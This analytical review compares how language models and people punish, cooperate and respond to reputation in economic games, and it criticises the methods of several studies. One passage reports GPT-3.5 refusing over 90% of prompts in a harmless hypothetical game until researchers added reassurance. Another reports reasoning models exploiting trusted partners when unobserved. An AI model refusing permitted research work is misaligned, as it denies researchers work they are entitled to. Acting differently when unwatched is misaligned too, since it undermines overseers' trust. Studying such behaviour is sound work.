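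Liu and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They ran 1,017 agents on each model in June and July 2025, for a total of 4,068. Follow-up experiments added 142 adults and more model runs, bringing the total to 796,100 decisions, of which models made about 92%.

All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of accepting) were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. Multiplying the odds by 12 would raise a punishment rate of one third to about 86%. The paper reports an odds ratio of 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, but its regression coefficient implies a far larger one.

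People punished steadily more often as the division went from equal (15:15) to 20:10. The models' punishment rates jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then barely changed, so a divider who kept one extra point was punished about as often as one who kept five. People punished less often as the cost of punishing rose, with roughly every three extra points cutting their odds of punishing by more than half. As the cost rose, the punishment rates of the two reasoning models fell less steeply than people's, DeepSeek-V3's hardly fell, and GPT-3.5's increased.

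The models therefore do not match the human average. Like people, they punish unfairness, and cost slightly deters all of them except GPT-3.5. But they respond more strongly to unfairness than people do, and less strongly to cost.

Part of the step may come from the models' instructions, which stated that giving exactly 15 may indicate a fair distribution and that other divisions are not absolutely fair. A model that took this literally would have been given the rule it later applied. People saw similar instructions but did not treat them as a rule.

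People's punishment may also rise gradually only on average, with each person having a sharp threshold. If a fifth of people start punishing at 16:14, another fifth at 17:13 and so on, the average rises smoothly. People would then differ from models mainly in how much their thresholds vary, because nearly all copies of a model have the same threshold. Comparing two prediction methods gives this some support. A program given the division, the cost and the player's emotion ratings, but not the player's identity, correctly predicted 77% of people's choices and 88% to 99% of the models'. *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a fixed dislike of inequality to the same people's choices, apparently with separate settings for each person, and got 86% right. The comparison is loose because the two methods use different information.

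The stakes also differed. People earned 0.01 yuan per point, so the most expensive punishment cost them about one US cent, while the models earned nothing.

### What the matching adds

Each copy of a model played as one participant. Its persona prompt gave that person's age, gender and location, along with scores for sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, depression, autistic traits and concern for others' payoffs. The prompt then instructed the model to forget that it was an AI.

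The matching gives both samples the same mix of traits, so an unusually forgiving group of people can't explain the gap. But it also draws the model's attention to justice and emotion before the game starts. The trait scores affected the models' punishment more than they affected punishment by the people who
 supplied them, which suggests that the models exaggerated the traits. When Liu and colleagues removed the personas, the relation between emotion and punishment became less like the human one. Some of the resemblance they report therefore comes from the persona prompts.

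### What a model's reported anger can mean

Players rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, from −100 to 100, and how strongly, both after seeing the division and after choosing. After unfair divisions, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. With cost held constant, the correlation between the pleasantness rating and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. People, o3-mini and both DeepSeek models also reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting.

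Liu and colleagues estimated how much each piece of information contributed to predicting the choices. For people, the division (34%) and the cost (31%) contributed most. For o3-mini (43%) and DeepSeek-R1 (41%), the pleasantness rating contributed most. The division contributed only 9% for o3-mini, probably because the model's ratings followed the division so closely that the prediction program could use either, and the 43% therefore doesn't show that a feeling outweighed fairness.

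Liu and colleagues also counted words in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and in people's explanations. The model used relatively more emotion words and fewer fairness words than people did, though the overall difference was small. Anger words were about 70% more frequent in reasoning that ended in punishment than in reasoning that ended in acceptance. Punishing in one round also predicted more negative language in later reasoning, and then more punishment. They did not see this escalation in people. But the task asked for emotion ratings in every round, so emotion words were to be expected, and written reasoning may not reflect what produced the choice.

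The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared play with and without the request to rate feelings. The request roughly doubled people's odds of punishing. It had about the same effect on o3-mini, but multiplied the odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. A separate group of people did sums on the same on-screen grid instead, and they punished less than those who rated their feelings. Liu and colleagues report no such control for the models.

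They interpret the result as causal evidence that emotion-like internal states, which arise from the situation, guide models' decisions. On this view, reporting the emotion strengthens its influence, as expressing anger does in people.

A plainer explanation is that each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. If the answer has to begin with a rating, the model first writes a negative number, and in its training text people who feel bad about a cheat probably tend to punish. The rating then affects the choice whether or not any feeling lies behind it. The title of the paper's first version, *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, suits this reading.

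Two details of the prompts support this explanation. To show the required format, the instructions included a sample answer in which the player gives a pleasantness rating of −33, punishes, and then gives a rating of +24, which is the pattern the study later found. In the sample answer for the version without ratings, the player also punishes, but nothing shows them feeling bad beforehand and better afterwards.

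People rated their feelings before they saw the cost, while the models got the division and the cost in one message and wrote their ratings and choice in one reply. A model's first rating could therefore already reflect the choice it was about to make. This may help explain why, as the cost rose, emotion had less influence on whether people punished but more on whether the reasoning models did.

A useful test would be to ask the models to rate how unfair the division was, without mentioning feelings. If that raised punishment just as much, emotion would have no special role. The models could have an internal state that works like anger, but the experiment's results can be explained without one.

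### Newer models often punish less

By August 2026, models in general no longer punished more than people. In the version of their paper presented that month, Lei and colleagues compared ten models with the same 1,017 people in the same game, again with personas and emotion ratings.

| Player | Punishment rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% |
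| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% |
| People | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.2% |

A player who punished every unequal division and no equal one, whatever the cost, would punish in 50 of 60 rounds, or 83%. Qwen3-235B Instruct punished at almost exactly this rate. GPT-5's punishment rate was close to people's only on average, and its emotion ratings varied far less than theirs.

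There is only thin evidence for Lei and colleagues' claim that models of middling ability enforce rules rigidly while the most capable ones show a more human leniency. The two models with the lowest scores on their ability test, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the closest to people, and the most capable, Gemini 3 Pro, was 22 points more lenient than people. With only ten models, the correlation between ability and punishment (−0.56) does not reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, though the paper calls it significant.

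Results for a single model can also change between studies. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a very similar 60-round game with 54 people and five models. As in *Outraged AI*, DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the cost of punishing. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to people, whereas GPT-3.5 was the least human-like of the four models in *Outraged AI*, possibly because it refused over 90% of the prompts in that study until the researchers added a message saying that the task was hypothetical and had no real consequences.

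### Does reasoning make models less willing to punish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares five pairs of models, one in each pair with explicit reasoning and one without, in six games. Three games measure cooperation: the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game. The other three measure punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model names the lowest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model has given a partner 50 points and received nothing back. In third-party punishment, it sees one player take 30 points from another, who loses 50. In the last two games, the model can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

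Each model played each game 100 times. The table gives percentages, first without reasoning and then with it. For the dictator and ultimatum games, these are average shares of the sum. For the other games, they show how often the model cooperated or punished.

| Models | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Lowest acceptable offer | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
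|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

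Cooperation fell in all five pairs. Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models also consistently reduce norm enforcement, but they acknowledge in their results that third-party punishment fell in only three pairs and rose slightly in the other two.

The cleanest comparisons come from Claude and Qwen, because the researchers could switch their reasoning on and off, whereas models in a pair such as GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning. With reasoning on, Claude still cooperated in 96% of prisoner's dilemmas, while Qwen went from always cooperating to never doing so. Prompting can also have a large effect. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 reasoning steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%.

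They also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures are consistent with a group's total gain compared with every member keeping all their points, for which the maximum is 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, at least in the early rounds, but the group as a whole earned less.

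*Outraged AI* found that models punish too much, and Li and Shirado found that reasoning often makes them punish less. Both can be true, because a reasoning model can punish less than its non-reasoning counterpart but still more than people. Li and Shirado had no human players to compare with. The DeepSeek models, the only ones in both studies, punished heavily in both, though the exact versions may differ.

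The games also differ. Li and Shirado's observers faced a theft that destroyed 20 points, and punishing it cost 6 of their 100 points. In *Outraged AI* the offence was a somewhat lopsided division, and the cheapest punishment that wasn't free cost a tenth of the observer's money. Because Li and Shirado tested only one low price, they could not measure sensitivity to cost. They also used no personas, asked for no emotion ratings and told the models that future interaction was uncertain.

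The reasoning model o1 let a theft go unpunished 41% of the time at a low price, but o3-mini, a later reasoning model from the same company, punished milder offences far more often than people did. The request for emotion ratings can't explain this difference, because it affected o3-mini about as much as it affected people. The difference might come from the personas, the instructions' definition of fairness, or the models themselves. Running both models with both sets of instructions would narrow down the possible explanations.

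Both studies also offered punishment as one of only two options. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of model agents discussed and wrote their own rules for three kinds of game. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another, although one of the games allowed it. Instead, they proposed penalties that the system or an overseer would impose. High punishment rates when models have only two options may therefore be weak evidence of what they would do if they had to come up with punishment themselves.

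## Repeated cooperation set against human data

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish a partner who defects by ceasing to cooperate, without paying a separate fee. Researchers can then observe whether cooperation resumes, which reveals more about a player's decision rule than a single choice does.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models. All five have long been superseded. The models played 1,224 ten-round games against one another, with two options per player. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the results so far, and labelled the options with letters such as J and F.

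In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma that GPT-4 played, two cooperators get 8 points each per round and two defectors get 5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the partner gets 0. GPT-4 always cooperated with a scripted partner that always cooperated. When the partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in all nine. It finished with 90 points and the partner with 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating from the second round on, it would have had 72 and the partner 82. Defecting therefore gave GPT-4 18 more points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54.

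Akata and colleagues call this play selfish and unforgiving, and point out that constant defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. "Unforgiving" fits better than "selfish", because a selfish player would also have defected against the partner that always cooperated, earning 100 points instead of 80. GPT-4's play looks more like grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the partner first defects and then always defecting. Changing the letters, currencies and cover stories made little difference. GPT-4 did cooperate again when told that players sometimes make mistakes, and earlier experiments had found that the same information makes people more forgiving.

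GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. The two players score only if they choose the same option. Each prefers a different one, and matching on it pays that player 10 points and the other 7. People often settle into taking turns. With a scripted partner that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 scored 50 points and the partner 35, when taking turns would have given each 85. GPT-4 could detect the pattern, since it predicted the partner's moves correctly from the fifth round on. When Akata and colleagues had it write down a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate.

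They also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. The participants knew only that they might face a person or an artificial agent. With the prediction step, people and GPT-4 coordinated more often and cooperated slightly more often, and more participants thought GPT-4 was a person. No two people played each other, so these sessions measure how people fare against GPT-4 but provide no human benchmark for its play.

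### The same networks, with models in place of people

A direct comparison requires a model to play a game that people have already played under the same rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) makes this comparison using one of the largest human experiments on cooperation.

The human data came from *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012). In that experiment, 625 people played on a lattice, a grid in which everyone had four neighbours, and 604 played on an uneven network, in which people had between 2 and 16. In each round a player made one choice, which applied to all their neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player got 7 for cooperating or 10 for defecting. For each neighbour who defected,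 they got nothing either way. Defecting therefore never earned less than cooperating, and with four cooperating neighbours it earned 40 instead of 28.

*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reports that cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% over 52 rounds on both networks. Some theories had predicted more cooperation on the uneven network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explain its absence by saying that people responded to what they and their neighbours had done in the previous round, and ignored how much the neighbours had earned. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) describes two moods in experiments of this kind. People in a cooperative mood cooperate more when more neighbours have just cooperated, while people in a defecting mood mostly defect whatever their neighbours did.

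Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put a model in every position on the same networks. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families. The prompts called the moves GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own earnings and, in the main runs, described the player as a high school student. Two other personas made little difference. The prompts also falsely stated that the neighbours were human, which the researchers report changed the results substantially.

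The nine models cooperated at very different rates on the lattice. Llama 4 (the version listed as 16x17b) came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its players, like people, cooperated less and less over the early rounds and then levelled off. They cooperated about equally on the two networks. In the table, "reshuffled" marks a control condition in which the neighbours changed every round. The spread is the standard deviation of players' individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

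| Condition | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Even the averages are only roughly alike. By the five-point standard that Bin Tareaf applied to one-shot games, Llama 4 could pass in only one of the four conditions. The lattice average is also weak evidence, because the researchers chose the model because of that average. Among nine models with widely varying averages, one was likely to be close to the human figure whether or not it played like a person.

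Matching the shape of the human curve over time is also an easy test, because any curve that starts high, drops and flattens would correlate with it. The correlation between the human and simulated curves was about 0.6 on both networks, but for changes from one round to the next it was only 0.28 on the lattice and 0.15 on the uneven network.

### Coin-flippers as a yardstick

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare the variety among players. To calculate it, one ranks each group from least to most cooperative, pairs people with simulated players by rank, and averages the gaps within the pairs. Suppose three people cooperate in 10%, 40% and 70% of rounds, and three simulated players in 30%, 40% and 50%. Both groups average 40%, but the gaps are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, so the distance is about 13 points.

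The researchers then tested how closely an imaginary population with no strategy would match the human data. Every player in it cooperates at random each round, with a probability equal to the human average. They also ran simulations in which a fifth of the players chose at random, with even odds, and Llama 4 controlled the rest. The table gives each population's distance from the human data in percentage points, so lower is better.

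| Condition | All Llama 4 | One-fifth random players | Weighted coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 10.1 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Uneven network | 9.1 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 13.6 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 10.9 | 9.3 | 12.6 |

In three of the four conditions, the coins were closer to people than Llama 4 was. The coins have an advantage because they start from the human average, and the distance between two distributions can never be smaller than the gap between their averages. On the uneven network, that gap accounts for all of Llama 4's 9.1-point distance from people. Its players there varied about as much as people did but cooperated less across the whole range. This variation probably came from the network, which gave some players 2 neighbours and others 16.

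On the lattice, where everybody had four neighbours, the cooperation rates of Llama 4's players varied little more than chance would produce. If every player cooperates with the same probability p in each of n rounds, chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With the human average of 0.368 and 52 rounds, that is 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. Llama 4's spread was 6.9 points. The human spread was 17.0 points, two and a half times what chance produces, which means that some people were consistently more cooperative than others. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest instead that independent choices around the average can largely explain human variety on the lattice. The simulated players had little basis for consistent differences, because they all ran on the same model with the same backstory, and each new prompt described only the previous round. Varying the temperature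 from player to player did not widen the spread.

People were also more consistent over time. On the lattice, they repeated their previous move 64% of the time, compared with the 54% expected if they had moved at random with the same cooperation rate. Llama 4's players repeated theirs 58% of the time, close to the 59% expected from random moves at their own cooperation rate.

Llama 4's players differed from people most in their decision rule. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperated, with one line for players who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected. Llama 4's players also responded to their neighbours, but often more steeply and not linearly. On the lattice, their chance of cooperating after a cooperative move differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After a defection, it differed by 22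 points, and the line sloped the opposite way from people's. Someone using these players to predict how people would react to more cooperative neighbours could get even the direction wrong.

Adding random players improved the fit, and adding many improved it more. With 60% random players on the lattice, the typical error in the average curve fell from 9.8 points to 4.9, and the distance in variety fell from 10.1 to 3.9. The error in the rule after a cooperative move kept shrinking, to about 3 points when 90% of the players were random. This match is accidental, because people who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, as a player flipping a fair coin would. Random players ignore their neighbours, so adding them cannot have captured how people respond to theirs. The researchers used 20% only as an illustration and warn against treating random players as a correction that makes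 the model human-like.

### Differences between companies and generations

Llama 4 was the best of nine models on one measure, and a different model could have produced quite different results. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in April 2026. The models played 38 games, ten of them about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts included the number of rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and scripted strategies. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only against the scripts, once per combination.

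Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives figures for six of the models.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
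| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Affonso compares the models' overall cooperation rates with a meta-analysis in which people cooperated in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The comparison is loose because the models played repeated games, often against scripts, and their rates pool ten different games, including one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 35.7% is close to the human figure, but this is weak evidence that it plays like a person.

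The last round gives a better comparison, because Affonso's human figure there comes from repeated games of known length. People cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds, and none of the six models in the table falls in that range. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 cooperated in most final rounds, which Affonso takes as a sign that it treats cooperation as valuable in itself. But it may just have been copying its partner's previous move. Its responses to cooperation and defection are close to that strategy, which also leads to cooperation in the tenth round whenever the partner cooperated in the ninth.

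Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperated right after a partner's defection. A player that copies its partner's last move also never cooperates right after a defection, but it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. Distinguishing a grudge from copying requires a partner that defects once and then cooperates, like the one Akata and colleagues used with GPT-4.

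Affonso also reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models. The OpenAI series contains only small models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, but GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time. Google's series ends with Gemini 3 Flash, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less. Cooperation changes between versions, but these figures do not establish a steady trend at either company.

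Some of the differences come from the opponents. Opus 4.6 played only against scripts, and its partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same company, also played against other models, and its partners had cooperated in 50%. If Haiku had followed the same rule but played partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, closing nearly half the gap between the two. This estimate is approximate because partners also react to how a model treats them.

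### Contributing whatever the risk

A player's rule may also depend on what is at stake. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game to study this, with climate change in mind. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six people start with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, it pays for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, and everyone keeps the money they did not contribute. If it falls short, everyone risks losing all they have left.

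If a group shares the burden equally, each member pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays and the chance of disaster is p, each member keeps €40 × (1 − p) on average, so paying is worthwhile for the group only when p is greater than one half. Paying nothing leaves each member with an average of €36 at a 10% risk and €4 at a 90% risk. Half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, people contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups across the whole experiment narrowly missed the target.

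Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games under these rules with five models. In the main experiment, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100%. In the standard prompt, the researchers wrote that the group "must" reach the target, hinted at an equal split and stated no personal goal. In another version, they used neutral wording and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

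The table shows how much each player contributed over the whole game, out of 40 units.

| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Standard prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% risk | Own payoff stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
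| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the standard prompt, every model except Grok 4.20 contributed about the equal share at any positive risk, and each of those models' averages differed by at most 0.2 units between risks below and above one half. Strong risk aversion could explain this, since a player who dreads losing everything may pay even to avoid a 10% chance of it. But four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, which risk aversion can't explain because a contribution there protects nothing. Milinski and colleagues did not test zero risk, so there is no human figure to compare with this result.

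No model contributed less without the hint about equal shares, so the hint was not the cause. Most models still paid at zero risk under the neutral wording. Stating the personal goal stopped Claude and Gemini from paying at zero risk, but they still paid the full share at 10% risk. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at low risk to the full share at high risk. People also contribute more as the risk rises.

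Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether contributing or keeping the money paid better on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each risk level but still contributed the same amount. Models that can work out the effect of an incentive therefore do not necessarily act on it.

The models responded more to other players than to risk. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners, and for every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions. Risk, alone or in combination with the partner's type, explained at most 5%. It would have explained half for a player who always made the most profitable choice. The models played 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be the equal share.

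Qwen3-235B's groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although they were on course for it until the last round, when almost every player contributed nothing. Only the high-risk results resemble the human pattern of narrowly missing the target. People contributed less when the risk was low, while Qwen's players contributed just as much. Qwen's players also skipped the last round as often when the group needed their money as when it did not. Groups of six Gemini players reached the target in every game. When one Qwen played with five copies of Gemini, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, and Qwen's missing last-round contribution was often enough to make the group fail.

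## Responding to a partner's record and to being observed

A player who meets a new partner every round cannot reward or punish anyone in person. It may still know how the partner treated others, and later partners may learn how it behaved. These two kinds of information can affect a choice independently, so each needs its own measure:

reputation gap = cooperation with well-reputed partners − cooperation with badly reputed partners

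observation effect = cooperation when others will see the choice − cooperation when the choice is anonymous

The reputation gap measures reputation sensitivity, and the observation effect measures image concern. Suppose one player cooperates with 80% of partners who have good reputations and 30% of those who have bad ones, whether or not anybody is watching. Its reputation gap is 0.5 and its observation effect is zero. Another player ignores partners' records but cooperates 70% of the time in public and 40% in private, so its reputation gap is zero and its observation effect is 0.3.

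### Strangers with a score

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how five small open models responded to a partner's record and to being observed. They ran the tests in May 2026. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are instruction-tuned, while Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo 3 7B Think are reasoning models. Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

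Jung and colleagues gave the models the partner's recent moves and the resulting image score, which ranged from −5 to +5. They counted +3 or more as a good reputation and −3 or less as a bad one. In half of the 1,000 trials they told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half they told it that the choice was anonymous.

| Models | Reputation gap | Observation effect |
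|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Both groups clearly respond to a partner's record. Calculating the points at stake can't explain this, because defecting always earns more in a single round. A wish to look good can't explain all of it either, since cooperation generally rose with the partner's score in private too. The one exception was that in private the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as exploiting the most trustworthy partners when nobody would find out.

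The observation effect is much weaker evidence. With 500 public and 500 private choices, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the instruction-tuned models' 4-point difference is hard to distinguish from zero. The reasoning models' 12-point difference is probably not chance, but the prompt could explain it. It told the models that cooperating in public would add 1 to their reputation score and defecting would subtract 1. If a model simply added these numbers to its payoff in the game, it would get 4 for either cooperating (3 + 1) or defecting (5 − 1) against a cooperating partner. Against a defecting partner, it would get 1 for cooperating (0 + 1) and 0 for defecting (1 − 1). Cooperation would then never be the worse choice, even if the model had no notion of what anybody thought of it. The models can't have reasoned this way most of the time,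 or the effect would have been far larger, but doing so occasionally would be enough to produce a 12-point difference.

No people played this task. The human image-scoring experiments used a donor game with real money, so they can't show whether a gap of 0.53 is large by human standards. Jung and colleagues report these results only as averages for the two groups, and their other tests show how much such averages can hide.

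### Generous and extortionate opponents

Those other tests concern direct reciprocity. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripted opponents that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had used with people in 2014. Each script sets the opponent's chance of cooperating based on what both players did in the previous round. The strongly generous script cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after the model has cooperated. If the model defects while the script cooperates, the script still cooperates 18% of the time in the next round. The strongly extortionate script defects in the first round and never cooperates after the model has defected. It cooperates 69% of the time after both players have cooperated, and 54% of the time after it has defected while the model cooperated.

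The table shows how much more each model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The last column gives the drop after betrayal, which is the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the opponent exploited it.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | +0.47 |
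| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and easy to exploit. Llama fits this description, since it cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. But Olmo, a reasoning model, distinguished between the opponents less than Gemma did, so the contrast between reasoning and instruction-tuned models comes from Qwen and DeepSeek.

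A large difference in the middle column also doesn't indicate good play. Against the strongly extortionate script, a player who always cooperates earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run (and the extortioner 3.7), whereas a player who always defects earns 1. Against the strongly generous script, constant cooperation earns 3 and constant defection about 2.2. A player who wanted only points and understood how the opponents behave would therefore cooperate with both and score close to zero on this measure. Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner means giving up points to resist unfairness. People do this, which is why Jung and colleagues treat it as the human pattern.

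Qwen may have refused for a different reason. In its written reasoning, it often calculated the expected payoff of a single round, assuming that the opponent would cooperate with some fixed probability. Defection always has the higher expected payoff in that calculation. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, the difference in Qwen's play between opponents rose from 0.53 to 0.80. Qwen then cooperated steadily with generous opponents but still stopped cooperating with extortionate ones, as people do, whereas a player that only maximised its total points would have kept cooperating. The reminder hardly changed Llama's play.

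Jung and colleagues also had five copies of a model play one another in pairs, with no way to recognise a partner from an earlier match. Telling two of the five to be forgiving cooperators raised the others' cooperation by 14 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek, but by only 1 for Olmo. It lowered the others' cooperation by 12 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. Cooperative players can therefore make others more or less cooperative, depending on the model, even when no player has an individual reputation.

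### When partners change

When partners change every round, a visible record of past play can in theory replace the threat of retaliation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two mechanisms using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Every model was told to maximise its own points. In one condition, the models played repeatedly with the same partners. In two others, they met new partners each round and saw each partner's last three rounds. In one of those two, they also saw the histories of the players that partner had met. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

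The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at the same time, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to name a number just below the other's. Average payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

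| Game | Single round | Same partners | New partners, own record | New partners, longer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
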